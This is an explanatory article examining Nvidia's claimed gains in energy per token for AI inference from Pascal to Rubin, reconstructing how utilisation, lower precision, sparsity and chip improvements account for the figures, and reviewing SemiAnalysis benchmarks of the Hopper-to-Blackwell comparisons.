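# Nvidia's claims of large gains in energy per token for AI inference

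## What Nvidia has claimed since 2024

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run. Since June 2024 it has claimed large gains in the energy efficiency of inference, which means running a finished model to produce output, as opposed to training it. Language models read and write text in word fragments called tokens. Nvidia first claimed that the energy its GPUs need per token had fallen by a factor of 45,000 over eight years, then by a factor of 100,000 over ten. It later claimed that six generations of chips had brought a millionfold increase in the number of tokens produced from the same electrical power.

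Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the first claim on 2 June 2024, in a keynote ahead of the Computex trade show in Taipei. He said that generating one token with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 17,000 joules on Pascal, Nvidia's 2016 generation of data-centre GPUs, and 0.4 joules on Blackwell, the generation then about to ship. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Computex 2024 Keynote Address* (2024) has the same two numbers in its live blog. Their ratio is 42,500, but Huang gave it as 45,000. The difference is probably due to rounding, since an unrounded Blackwell figure of 0.38 joules would give about 45,000.

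Neither number can have come from a service in use, because Huang called a GPT-4 chatbot on Pascal "practically impossible" and customers did not yet have Blackwell. Nvidia also had to assume a size for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not disclosed when it released the model. According to The Next Platform's description of the slides in *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024), Nvidia assumed 1.8 trillion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token.

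Huang gave two other ratios in the same few minutes, and people confuse them with the 45,000. One was a roughly 1,000-fold rise in peak computing speed from Pascal to Blackwell, which The Next Platform calculated as 1,053-fold, or 263-fold without the switch to lower-precision numbers. The other was a 350-fold fall in the energy needed to train GPT-4, from 1,000 gigawatt-hours to three. IoT World Today reported the 350 as a saving in *running* GPT-4, which understates Huang's claim about running it by a factor of 130.

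That factor of 130 is odd, because the chips are the same and the model is nominally the same too. Better silicon should have helped inference about as much as it helped training, so a large part of the 45,000-fold gain must come from something specific to generating text.

### Two light bulbs for two days

Huang compared the 17,000 joules to the energy used by light bulbs. According to *英伟达黄仁勋COMPUTEX 2024最新主题演讲英文字幕*, a subtitle transcript of the talk, he said that generating one token took two bulbs, "200 watts running for two days".

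The comparison is wrong by a factor of about 2,000. A watt is one joule per second and two days are 172,800 seconds, so two 100-watt bulbs would use about 35 million joules in that time. 17,000 joules would light them for 85 seconds. Chiang, in *Think in Context*, mistakenly transcribed the Pascal figure as 177,000 joules, but even that would light them for only about 15 minutes. The Next Platform repeated the comparison without checking it.

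The other conversions in the passage are plausible. A thousand gigawatt-hours would run a one-gigawatt data centre for about six weeks, compared with the month Huang gave. Three gigawatt-hours spread over 10,000 GPUs for ten days is 1,250 watts per GPU, which is believable. The bulb conversion therefore looks like a slip on stage, and it isn't evidence for or against the 17,000 figure. Taken literally, though, it would turn a 45,000-fold gain into an 86-million-fold gain.

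### Joules per token and tokens per megawatt

Energy per token is power divided by speed. A system that draws 1,000 watts and writes 100 tokens per second spends 10 joules on each. Nvidia's later claims use throughput per megawatt, which is the same quantity upside down. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so:

tokens per second per megawatt = 1,000,000 ÷ joules per token

A thousandfold fall in energy per token means a thousandfold rise in tokens per second per megawatt. Blackwell's 0.4 joules per token is equivalent to 2.5 million tokens per second per megawatt, and Pascal's 17,000 joules per token is equivalent to 59.

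The conversion works only if both figures are based on the same measure of power, which can be that of the chip, the server or the whole building with its cooling. On a page about the cost of tokens, Nvidia lists its H200 GPU at 90 tokens per second per GPU and 54,000 tokens per second per megawatt. This implies 600 GPUs per megawatt, or about 1,670 watts per GPU, more than twice Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the chip.

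Speed is harder to pin down than power. A chip's advertised maximum speed is its peak FLOPS, the most arithmetic operations it can do per second. Dividing that by rated power gives peak FLOPS per watt. Nvidia can raise the peak by lowering the precision, the number of bits used for each number. Going from 16 bits (FP16) to 8 (FP8) or 4 (FP4) makes the arithmetic faster and uses less energy, but makes the values coarser. Nvidia can also quote the speed with sparsity, a hardware mode that doubles the advertised peak by skipping half the values in a calculation.

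Real workloads reach only part of the peak, a share called utilisation. In text generation, it depends heavily on batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together. The GPU has to read the model from memory to generate each token, and requests in the same batch share each read. But larger batches make each user wait longer, so operators have to balance total throughput against interactivity, the tokens per second each user gets.

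Serving each user faster can greatly increase the energy used per token. According to an Nvidia explainer that TechPowerUp reposted, one megawatt of Hopper GPUs (the generation before Blackwell) produces 180,000 tokens per second at maximum volume, or 225 for a single user at the fastest setting. Maximum volume works out to 5.6 joules per token. The fastest setting would take about 4,400 joules per token if the whole site really served just that one user, 800 times as much on the same hardware.

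Nvidia's data-centre generations since 2016 run Pascal, Volta, Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, the last of these from 2026. With Blackwell it began selling the NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs joined by fast links work as one system. For Pascal to Blackwell there is a second set of Nvidia figures, dated May 2025, in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide collection from an investment firm. They are in tokens per megawatt-year, and a megawatt-year is about 31.5 trillion joules. Converted to common units, Nvidia's published figures look like this:

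| Generation | Joules per token | Tokens per second per megawatt | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 17,000 | 59 | Computex keynote, 2024 |
| Pascal | 24,000 | 41 | BOND |
| Hopper | 5.6 | 180,000 | TechPowerUp, maximum volume |
| Hopper | 10.5 | 95,000 | BOND |
| Hopper (H200) | 18.5 | 54,000 | Nvidia, token-cost page |
| Blackwell | 0.49 | 2.1 million | BOND |
| Blackwell | 0.4 | 2.5 million | Computex keynote, 2024 |
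| Blackwell (GB300) | 0.36 | 2.8 million | Nvidia, token-cost page |

The three Hopper figures differ by more than a factor of three. Joules per token depends on the chip, the model and how the model is run, so the details Nvidia disclosed with each claim matter a great deal.

### From 45,000 to a million

Nvidia also made the Computex claim on its blog. In *Sustainable Strides*, Harris described a 45,000-fold gain in running large language models "over the last eight years". The post also gives a smaller figure, a 10,000-fold gain for "AI training and inference" between 2016 and 2025, from the P100 (the Pascal chip) to Grace Blackwell. Harris did not explain how training and inference are weighted in the smaller figure.

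Nvidia raised the claimed gain to 100,000-fold in October 2024, at its AI Summit in Washington. Its write-up of the keynote by Bob Pette, its vice president for enterprise platforms, credits accelerated computing with cutting the energy used to generate tokens by that factor. The write-up doesn't name the starting chip or the AI model, or explain the method, for that figure, although it mentions GPT-4 for a separate claim of a gain of up to 2,000-fold in training. A Network World report, reproduced in GIXtools' *As global AI energy usage mounts, Nvidia claims efficiency gains*, gives the period as ten years, from "Nvidia chips from a decade ago" to Blackwell. In 2014 the older chips would have been Kepler chips, two generations older than Pascal.

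Between June and October, the training claim grew almost sixfold, from 350 to 2,000, while the inference claim only a little more than doubled. Measuring from an older, worse chip could explain larger claims, but it should have raised both by roughly the same factor, so it doesn't explain these increases very well.

Nvidia disclosed more about the May 2025 figures in BOND's collection than about any others in the series. They run from Pascal in 2016 to Blackwell in 2024 and show a 50,000-fold gain in tokens per megawatt-year. Nvidia compared a theoretical $1 billion data centre with 46,000 Pascal GPUs drawing 37 megawatts to one with 11,000 Blackwell GPUs drawing 21 megawatts, both running inference on a GPT-style mixture-of-experts model. The slide omits the model's size, the batch size, the precision and the speed each user gets, so an outsider still could not reproduce the result.

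At Climate Week in New York in September 2025, Nvidia repeated the larger figure, saying that the energy efficiency of language-model inference had improved 100,000-fold "in the past 10 years". It named no chips, model or method. The figure was the same as in Pette's talk, although the ten-year period had moved forward by a year, which suggests that nobody had recalculated it.

In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia wrote that it had improved inference throughput per megawatt 1,000,000-fold across six architecture generations, and pointed to a chart. Wang (2026) covered the piece on 25 March 2026 in *NVIDIA Claims 1 Million X Efficiency Gains Across Six GPU Generations*. Nvidia's text doesn't specify a starting chip, model or method for the claim. Rubin is the newest platform it discusses, and the six generations ending with Rubin start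 with Pascal, so the baseline is most likely the one from Computex. If so, a token would now take 0.017 joules.

A rough reconstruction gets close to the million. Harris put Blackwell's efficiency at 25 times Hopper's. By March 2026 Nvidia was claiming up to 50 times for newer Blackwell racks and software, and up to another tenfold gain for Rubin. Going from 25 to 50 doubles the 45,000, and multiplying by ten for Rubin gives 900,000. Nvidia has not said it calculated the number this way. If it did, it multiplied best-case results for three different models: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.

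Comparisons with cars accompanied these claims, and they are no more reliable than the one with light bulbs. For the 10,000-fold figure, Harris wrote that a car with the same improvement would get 280,000 miles per gallon and reach the moon on less than a gallon, which is right if the car starts at 28 miles per gallon. For the million-fold figure, Nvidia wrote that one gallon would take a car to the moon and back, which understates the claimed gain. From the same starting point, that trip would require a gain of only about 17,000-fold, and a million-fold gain would allow nearly 60 round trips.

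Nvidia's inference claims do not rise steadily over time. The figure was 50,000 in May 2025, but 100,000 in announcements before and after it. Plotting the claims on one curve would give a misleading rate of progress.

### From sustainability to revenue

Nvidia first used these numbers to answer worries about AI's electricity use. Caulfield's summary of the 2024 keynote for Nvidia's blog, *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*, gives Huang's message as "accelerated computing is sustainable computing." Huang argued that adding GPUs to ordinary processors makes a job up to 100 times faster for three times the power. The summary leaves out the 45,000, which compares new GPUs with old ones rather than with ordinary processors. Harris and Pette nevertheless put the two comparisons side by side under the same slogan, and at Climate Week Nvidia used the 100,000 to demonstrate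 that slogan. Huang had joked that "CEO math is not accurate, but it is correct" when discussing the savings from buying GPUs, about 50 minutes before he showed the joules-per-token slide.

Total energy use is energy per token times the number of tokens, which has been growing fast, so even an accurate figure for energy per token would not show whether AI is sustainable. Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026) noted that total AI energy demand keeps surging while each generation of chips delivers more.

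In its later argument, Nvidia presents that growth as a selling point. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, so a chip that makes more tokens per megawatt gives its owner more to sell. Pette was already telling the Washington audience in 2024 that tokens are intelligence and intelligence is money. By its March 2026 post, Nvidia was calling data centres "token factories" and revenue per megawatt the metric for running one. Huang said at Computex 2026 that with one gigawatt and no way to get more, "throughput per watt is revenues because every token is profitable", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on energy efficiency*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, noted that Huang's slogan had changed from "the more you buy, the more you save" to "the more you buy, the more you make".

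Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, thought parts of Huang's case for the "AI factory" at Nvidia's developer conference that year had a weak basis. A year later, Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, counted how often Huang said "tokens" on stage. Huang used the word mostly when explaining how much money new hardware would make, and not at all when discussing advances in AI itself.

The revenue argument is arithmetically sound, but it assumes that the price of a token doesn't fall. With power fixed, revenue is tokens per megawatt times price. In Nvidia's figures in BOND's collection, the $1 billion data centre's yearly revenue rises from $240,000 with Pascal to $7 billion with Blackwell. Both work out to about $5 per million tokens, and a footnote says the price is assumed to be flat. But in the March 2026 post, Nvidia also advertises token costs up to 35 times lower than Hopper's. If competing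 data centres buy the same chips and pass on the saving, much of the gain goes to the buyers of tokens.

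## What the 45,000-fold figure assumes

Nvidia has not published the calculation behind the 45,000-fold figure, but public chip specifications narrow down what it could be. The estimate below combines those specifications with an outside guess at GPT-4's design, and Nvidia has not confirmed the estimate. Better chips account for a factor of about 29, lower precision for 4 and sparsity for 2. The remaining factor of about 180 comes from comparing Blackwell GPUs that are fairly busy with Pascal GPUs that spend nearly all their time waiting.

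### The least energy a token could take

The first input is the amount of arithmetic per token. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, put GPT-4 at 55 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 16 "experts" of 111 billion parameters each. The total is 1.83 trillion, close to Nvidia's figure of 1.8 trillion. Outsiders usually assume that the model uses two experts per token, in which case 277 billion parameters are active. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 0.55 trillion operations.

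A chip running at its peak speed and rated power would then use:

minimum joules per token = operations per token × watts ÷ peak operations per second

Nvidia sold the P100 in two main versions. According to Nvidia's datasheets, the faster one is rated at 21.2 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) at FP16 and 300 watts, which gives a minimum of 7.8 joules per token. The other, which plugs into an ordinary PCIe server slot, is rated at 18.7 TFLOPS and 250 watts, which gives 7.4 joules. Nvidia's keynote slide lists 19 TFLOPS, which matches the slower card, so pairing that speed with 300 watts would make the P100 look less efficient than either version. The estimate here uses the faster card.

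Nvidia's GB200 specifications list 40,000 TFLOPS at FP4 with sparsity for a module with two Blackwell GPUs, or 20,000 per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists 1,200 watts per GPU. At those figures, the minimum is 0.033 joules per token.

Nvidia's figure of 17,000 joules per token for Pascal is about 2,200 times the minimum for that chip, and its figure of 0.4 joules for Blackwell is 12 times the minimum. If the GPUs draw their rated power, the Pascal chips are running at 0.05% of their peak speed and the Blackwell chips at 8%.

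The generations in between fit the same pattern. Wright (2024), in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*, an Nvidia presentation given in Prague, has joules per token for all five:

| Generation | Peak speed used | Rated power | Minimum joules per token | Nvidia's joules per token | Nvidia's figure ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal (P100) | 21.2 TFLOPS, FP16 | 300 W | 7.8 | 17,000 | 2,200 |
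| Volta (V100) | 125 TFLOPS, FP16 | 300 W | 1.3 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Ampere (A100) | 620 TFLOPS, FP16 with sparsity | 400 W | 0.36 | 150 | 420 |
| Hopper (H100) | 4,000 TFLOPS, FP8 with sparsity | 700 W | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 20,000 TFLOPS, FP4 with sparsity | 1,200 W | 0.033 | 0.4 | 12 |

Nvidia's figure gets closer to the minimum with every generation. The largest improvement is the last, from 100 times the minimum to 12 times.

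### Splitting the gain into factors

The minimum itself fell 236-fold from Pascal to Blackwell, and three things account for that. At FP16 without sparsity, a GB200 GPU does 2,500 TFLOPS, so speed per watt rose from 0.071 to 2.08 TFLOPS, a factor of 29.5. Moving from FP16 to FP4 multiplies the peak by 4, and counting sparsity doubles it. Higher utilisation has to supply the rest:

29.5 × 4 × 2 × 180 ≈ 42,500

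The guess about GPT-4's active parameters does not affect these factors, because both chips run the same model and the parameter count cancels out. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, utilisation accounts for about half the total gain.

This also explains most of the difference between Huang's inference claim and his 350-fold claim for training. Training processes huge numbers of tokens at once, which keeps even old chips busy, so there is much less idle time to eliminate. The 350-fold claim is only about 1.5 times the 236-fold gain in peak speed per watt.

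The four factors are one way to divide up the gain, and other splits are possible. Sparsity is the simplest example. Nvidia has not said whether the model behind the 0.4-joule figure skips half its values. If it doesn't, the hardware's sparsity mode contributed nothing, and its factor of 2 should be counted under utilisation, raising that factor to 360.

The share of the gain credited to each improvement also depends on the order in which the improvements are counted, although the total stays the same. If the Pascal system had arithmetic units 29 times more efficient but the same memory and links, energy per token would barely fall, because its chips were hardly doing any arithmetic. If it first reached Blackwell's 8% utilisation, each token would take 94 joules, and the more efficient units would then cut that by the full factor of 29.

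"Utilisation" is also a slightly misleading name for the 180, because some of it comes from faster memory and links, not better management. Faster memory and links reduce the time the arithmetic units spend waiting for data. In its March 2026 post, Nvidia credited its gains since Hopper to number formats, memory and links together, without saying how much each contributed.

### A roomful of GPUs for four tokens a second

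At FP16 each parameter takes two bytes, so the model takes up about 3.7 terabytes. A Pascal P100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 229 of them, drawing about 69 kilowatts, with no space left for users' conversations.

At 17,000 joules per token, all 229 together would produce about four tokens per second. Their peak arithmetic speed would allow nearly 9,000.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, explains much of this. Writing one token means reading the 277 billion active parameters, or 554 gigabytes at FP16. The P100 reads 732 gigabytes per second. If each card holds a few layers of the model, a token has to pass through the cards in sequence, and the reading takes about 0.76 seconds in total. A single conversation would get 1.3 tokens per second from the entire cluster, with almost every card idle at any moment. That would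 use about 52,000 joules per token, so Nvidia's figure of 17,000 is what one would expect with about three conversations running at once.

Three is very few. If each card worked on a different conversation, the same cluster could in principle produce about 300 tokens per second at 230 joules each, even if no two requests ever shared a read. The figure of 17,000 joules per token is about 75 times higher.

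Blackwell's 0.4 joules per token requires about 340 requests to share each read of the model. Reading the whole model at FP4 means moving about 916 gigabytes, which takes roughly 137 joules at the GB200's bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and its rated power. Nvidia therefore appears to compare a Pascal system serving very few requests at once with a Blackwell system serving hundreds.

Nvidia may have had a reason for leaving the Pascal system so empty. The last step in its series, from 10 joules to 0.4, is a 25-fold drop, which matches the 25-fold gain in energy efficiency that Wright claims for Blackwell over Hopper on a separate slide. The test conditions in that slide's footnote include a new token for each user every 50 milliseconds. At 0.76 seconds, Pascal is about 15 times too slow. Meeting the limit would require splitting every layer across many cards so that they read their shares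 at the same time.

In Patel and Nishball's simplified example with 16 modern GPUs, each user gets 4.4 tokens per second when tokens pass from one GPU to the next, and 69.9 when the GPUs split each layer. But the example leaves out the time GPUs spend communicating. GPUs that share a layer have to exchange results several times before they can start on the next one, and GPT-4 is thought to have 120 layers.

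The P100's links were poorly suited to splitting a model across many cards. Nvidia lists 160 gigabytes per second over NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, and 32 over PCIe, while a Blackwell GPU has 1,800 over NVLink. Nvidia's P100 server joined only eight cards by NVLink, so a cluster of 229 would need 29 servers, with a slower network between them. Patel and Nishball write that splitting layers across servers "murders your performance", and they were describing Hopper, a newer generation than the P100's Pascal. If Nvidia applied the 50-millisecond rule to Pascal, that would explain the poor baseline, but Nvidia has not said whether it did.

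The test described in the same footnote used prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 1,028, so the model had to process about 32 input tokens for every token it wrote. Even at peak speed with sparsity, that takes 1.1 joules per written token, nearly three times the 0.4 that Nvidia claims for Blackwell. The 0.4 figure either leaves out the energy for reading the prompt, counts input tokens as well as written ones, or comes from a different test with shorter prompts.

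### Nvidia's billion-dollar data centre

The data-centre comparison that BOND reprinted in 2025 provides a partial check. It gives yearly tokens and total power, from which energy per token follows directly:

| Generation | GPUs | Peak speed (exaFLOPS) | Tokens per year | Power | Joules per token, calculated | Joules per token, Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 46,000 | 1 | 50 billion | 37 MW | 23,300 | 17,000 |
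| Volta | 43,000 | 5 | 1 trillion | 34 MW | 1,070 | 1,200 |
| Ampere | 28,000 | 17 | 5 trillion | 25 MW | 158 | 150 |
| Hopper | 16,000 | 63 | 58 trillion | 19 MW | 10.3 | 10 |
| Blackwell | 11,000 | 220 | 1,375 trillion | 21 MW | 0.48 | 0.4 |

(BOND's own row of tokens per megawatt-year has 2.9 billion for Volta, which must be a misprint for 29 billion. Its rounded entry for Pascal gives 24,000 joules instead of 23,300.)

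The two series are so close that they probably come from the same Nvidia performance model. The check therefore helps explain the claim but does little to confirm it.

The table does support the estimate that utilisation is the largest factor. Peak speed rises 220-fold while yearly tokens rise 27,500-fold, so each unit of advertised speed yields 125 times as many tokens on Blackwell as on Pascal. That is somewhat less than 180 but of the same order. The gain remains even though Nvidia's peak figure already counts every advantage, since 11,000 GPUs can reach 220 exaFLOPS only if Nvidia is counting FP4 with sparsity.

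Part of the difference comes from how Nvidia counts power. The table implies about 800 watts per Pascal GPU and 1,900 per Blackwell GPU, so it must include servers and perhaps cooling. These figures are 2.7 times the P100's rated power but only 1.6 times the GB200's. If the keynote's 17,000 joules also included 800 watts per card, the 229-card cluster would produce about 11 tokens per second instead of four, which would still leave it almost idle.

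### How much the chips improved

The Next Platform calculated that peak speed rose 263-fold without the switch to FP4. That figure still counts sparsity, and without sparsity the gain is about 132-fold. Both figures are per GPU, and a GB200 GPU has nearly five times the rated power of the P100 card with 19 TFLOPS. Without FP4 or sparsity, Nvidia's thousandfold gain is therefore about 27-fold per watt.

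Longer-run data give a similar number. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. For the best chip of each year, FP16 speed per watt without sparsity grew 55.4% a year, which compounds to 34-fold over eight years. Like the estimate above, the trend uses peak speeds and rated power, so it describes the chips' best possible performance.

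Memory bandwidth per watt improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew 19.4% a year, or about fourfold in eight years. From the P100 to the GB200, it rose only 2.7-fold. The P100 set a high baseline because it was Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory and had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier models.

Text generation is often limited by memory. If two systems spend all their time reading parameters and no requests share a read, the gain is 2.7-fold from memory times 4-fold from storing parameters in fewer bits, or about 11-fold. If both are limited by arithmetic, the gain is 118-fold, or 236-fold with sparsity. Based on the specifications, the gain between equally well-used Pascal and Blackwell chips should therefore be between about 11-fold and 236-fold, depending on the workload, which is far below 45,000-fold.

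### Whether lower precision should count

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to charts that start at FP16 and end at FP4. They consider this questionable as a record of progress and clearly wrong as a basis for forecasts, because the number of bits cannot keep shrinking. Nvidia's chart implies that chips' AI speed grew 138% a year. The fastest growth Del Sozzo and colleagues found at a constant precision was 73% a year, including sparsity.

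The forecasting objection is hard to answer because going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more would leave a single bit. But there is a good case for counting FP4 in the historical claim. Customers pay for text, so if the text is about as good, the energy saving is real. The Next Platform thought the reduction was possible "without substantially hurting LLM performance" because of better data formats, software and hardware.

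Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained the saving in a talk at the National University of Singapore (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). He compared the process to long multiplication, in which every bit of one number has to be multiplied by every bit of the other, so halving the bits in both numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. He also said that Nvidia's 4-bit format is about as accurate as 6-bit formats because of how it scales values. This is an achievement, but it doesn't establish that the format is as accurate as a 16-bit format.

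Nvidia's comparison also uses modern compression for Blackwell but apparently not for Pascal, where it could have provided some of the same saving. An operator could store the model in 4-bit form on P100s and convert the numbers back to 16 bits for the arithmetic. The parameters would then fit on 58 cards instead of 229. If the smaller cluster still produced four tokens per second, energy per token would fall to about 4,300 joules without new hardware.

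Nvidia attributes more of its chips' progress to number formats than to anything else. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, reported Dally's breakdown of a 1,000-fold gain in single-GPU inference speed over ten years: a factor of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from smaller transistors and 2 from sparsity. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended this to Blackwell, for a gain of about 5,000-fold in 12 years. The factor for number formats rose to 32 and the factor for smaller transistors to 3. Dally also added a factor of 2 for chip area, because a Blackwell GPU is two large chips joined together, and said of this factor in Singapore, "We kind of cheated a little bit".

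Complex instructions were the main thing Pascal lacked. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a simple multiply-and-add takes 1.5, so an older GPU spent 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. From Volta onwards, one instruction could do 128 operations on small blocks of numbers. The arithmetic then took 110 picojoules, while the overhead was still 30. This sort of redesign probably accounts for most of the 29-fold gain in FP16 speed per watt, since smaller transistors gave only a threefold gain even over the longer period.

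Dally's split differs slightly from the one above. It assigns a factor of 4 to the move from 32 bits to 16, which leaves 8 for the move from 16 to 4. Peak speeds on the GB200 imply only 4 for that second move. Using Dally's factor of 8 would double the gain attributed to number formats and halve the gain attributed to the rest of the chip.

Dally's slides also show a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over 12 years, starting with Kepler in 2012 and including the effects of lower precision and sparsity. In the keynote, Huang claimed a gain 36 times larger over a period four years shorter, but his figure was for an entire system running one enormous model, while Dally's was for chips at their peak.

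### A baseline that never existed

No model like GPT-4 existed when Nvidia launched Pascal in 2016. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. An Nvidia chart by Tirumala and Wong (2024) shows model sizes growing 70,000-fold in a decade. It starts with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, and ends with the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in the keynote. A single P100's memory could hold about 300 copies of ResNet-50. An operator at the time could make full use of that card by running large batches of images, and didn't need to connect hundreds of cards.

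Nobody would have built the 229-card cluster to sell four tokens a second. The GPUs alone would have cost over $1.1 million at $5,000 per card, The Next Platform's estimate of the launch price. No data centre ever used 17,000 joules per token and then cut that 45,000-fold, though the figure fairly illustrates why GPT-4 had to wait for better hardware.

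## How analysts have tested Nvidia's generation-to-generation claims

Outsiders have done little to check the 45,000-fold or millionfold totals directly. Comparisons between one generation and the next are easier to check, because Nvidia says more about the test and other people can eventually run both systems. SemiAnalysis has examined three of these comparisons in detail. In each, roughly the gain Nvidia claimed was attainable under particular conditions, but the gain was much smaller under more typical ones.

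### Hopper to Blackwell, 2024

When Nvidia introduced Blackwell in 2024, it claimed that a GB200 NVL72 rack would run very large language models 30 times as fast as Hopper, with 25 times the energy efficiency. As in the test described earlier, prompts have 32,768 tokens, answers have about 1,000, and each user gets a new token every 50 milliseconds. Nvidia's product page also lists a five-second limit for the first token. The Hopper system consists of eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand, a network much slower than NVLink. Nvidia labels the results "projected".

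Patel and Nishball rebuilt the comparison in a performance simulator. They used the H200 as the Hopper chip, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. They first objected that Nvidia ran the GB200 at FP4 and the H200 at FP8. Hopper cannot do arithmetic at FP4, but it can store a model at FP4, which lets it read the model from memory faster. When they removed the precision difference, the simulated gain fell from 30-fold to about 18-fold.

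The long prompts also lower the H200's throughput. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads them. By the earlier estimate of GPT-4's size, one 32,768-token prompt needs about 18,000 trillion operations. At peak speed without sparsity, these would take one H200 nine seconds at FP8 and one GB200 GPU under two seconds at FP4. An H200 cluster that accepted many prompts at once would miss the five-second limit, so it has to run small batches, which keep its total throughput low. With 512-token prompts, 2,000-token answers and the same time limits, Patel and Nishball's simulated gain was less than 8-fold.

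For its chart, Nvidia also split each layer of the model across 64 GPUs, which Patel and Nishball call the worst possible arrangement for the H200. The GPUs in a GB200 rack exchange results at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, but Hopper GPUs in different servers get only about 50. In the simulator, throughput per GPU dropped 23% when the split first extended beyond one server, while each user's speed rose from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second. Throughput dropped again beyond 16 GPUs and beyond 32. Still, the comparison isn't purely a trick, because an operator who had to give every user 20 tokens per second on Hopper might have had no good arrangement.

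Chip specifications explain little of the claimed 30-fold gain. Patel and Nishball calculate that the GB200 does 47% more FP16 arithmetic per watt than the H100, using twice the area of silicon. They attribute most of the claimed gain to lower numerical precision and to the way the rack connects its GPUs. They considered the performance gains "still remarkable" after removing what they called marketing gimmicks.

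Their corrected ratios measure speed. The energy gain should be smaller because each GB200 GPU is rated at 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H200. Adjusting for that difference reduces the 18-fold gain to about 10-fold and the 8-fold gain to less than 5-fold. Nvidia claims a 30-fold gain in speed and a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency, which implies that Blackwell needs only 1.2 times as much power per GPU. Nvidia may be counting savings on cooling, since it compares a liquid-cooled rack with air-cooled servers.

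Patel and Nishball conceded that AI agents might one day use even longer prompts than Nvidia had assumed. They do in SemiAnalysis' 2026 test based on coding agents, where the median input is 140,000 tokens. But an agent mostly resends text that the system has already processed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that, for the median request, a system could in theory reuse 99.2% of the input. Long prompts therefore no longer necessarily require the heavy arithmetic that penalised the H200 in 2024.

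### Hopper to Blackwell Ultra, February 2026

By 2026, SemiAnalysis could measure performance instead of simulating it, using InferenceX, its open-source benchmark that runs current serving software on real GPUs. On 16 February, Nvidia cited InferenceX when it claimed that the GB300 NVL72, a rack of improved "Blackwell Ultra" GPUs, delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reported the claim the same day.

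The peak benchmark results in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) were even more favourable. The tests ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At 116 tokens per second per user, a GB300 GPU at FP4 produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100 at FP8. With both at FP8, the maximum was 65 times as many. The older GB200 produced 98 times as many tokens as the H100 at 116 tokens per second per user, and 55 times as many at 75.

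These ratios are per GPU, and a GB300 uses more power than an H100. If it uses about twice as much, including its share of the rack's power, the 100-fold gain per GPU becomes the 50-fold gain per unit of energy that Nvidia claims. Nvidia says in its announcement that the gains are largest at low latency, meaning fast replies, but doesn't give an exact speed. The 50-fold figure therefore probably applies near 116 tokens per second per user and compares FP4 with FP8.

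Most customers got slower replies than that. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of DeepSeek-R1 served about 35 tokens per second per user. At 40 tokens per second, Blackwell's advantage in tokens per dollar was 9.7-fold, compared with 65-fold at 116. Nvidia's announcement also cites an analysis by Signal65, another research firm, in which the GB200 rack delivered more than 10 times Hopper's tokens per watt. A gain of about tenfold is therefore a better estimate for an ordinary chatbot in early 2026.

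Nvidia also uses a 50-fold figure for a different measure. On its product page, it says the GB300 rack gives a 50-fold "overall increase in AI factory output performance" over Hopper, but does not define output. The figure is probably the product of a tenfold gain in speed for each user and a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt. If so, energy per token falls only fivefold. Bacudo's report does not confuse this figure with the February one, which it gives as throughput per megawatt.

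Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis recalled the firm's 2024 criticism and wrote that Huang had "under promised & overdelivered" on the 30-fold claim. They had a fair point, since the H100s in their test used the best serving techniques available and still lost by a wide margin. But the test used a different model from the 2024 one, at almost six times the speed per user, and the 100-fold figure has the same mismatch between FP4 and FP8 that SemiAnalysis had objected to. At the speed closest to the original 20 tokens per second, the result was 9.7-fold, well short of 30.

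The benchmark has other limits, most of which SemiAnalysis acknowledges. It used random text and did not let systems reuse prompts they had already processed. It checked answer quality with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that are easy for current models, so a small loss from FP4 might not show up, though FP8 did score very slightly higher. Nvidia also lent the GB300 racks, and its engineers helped tune both the Hopper and the Blackwell systems.

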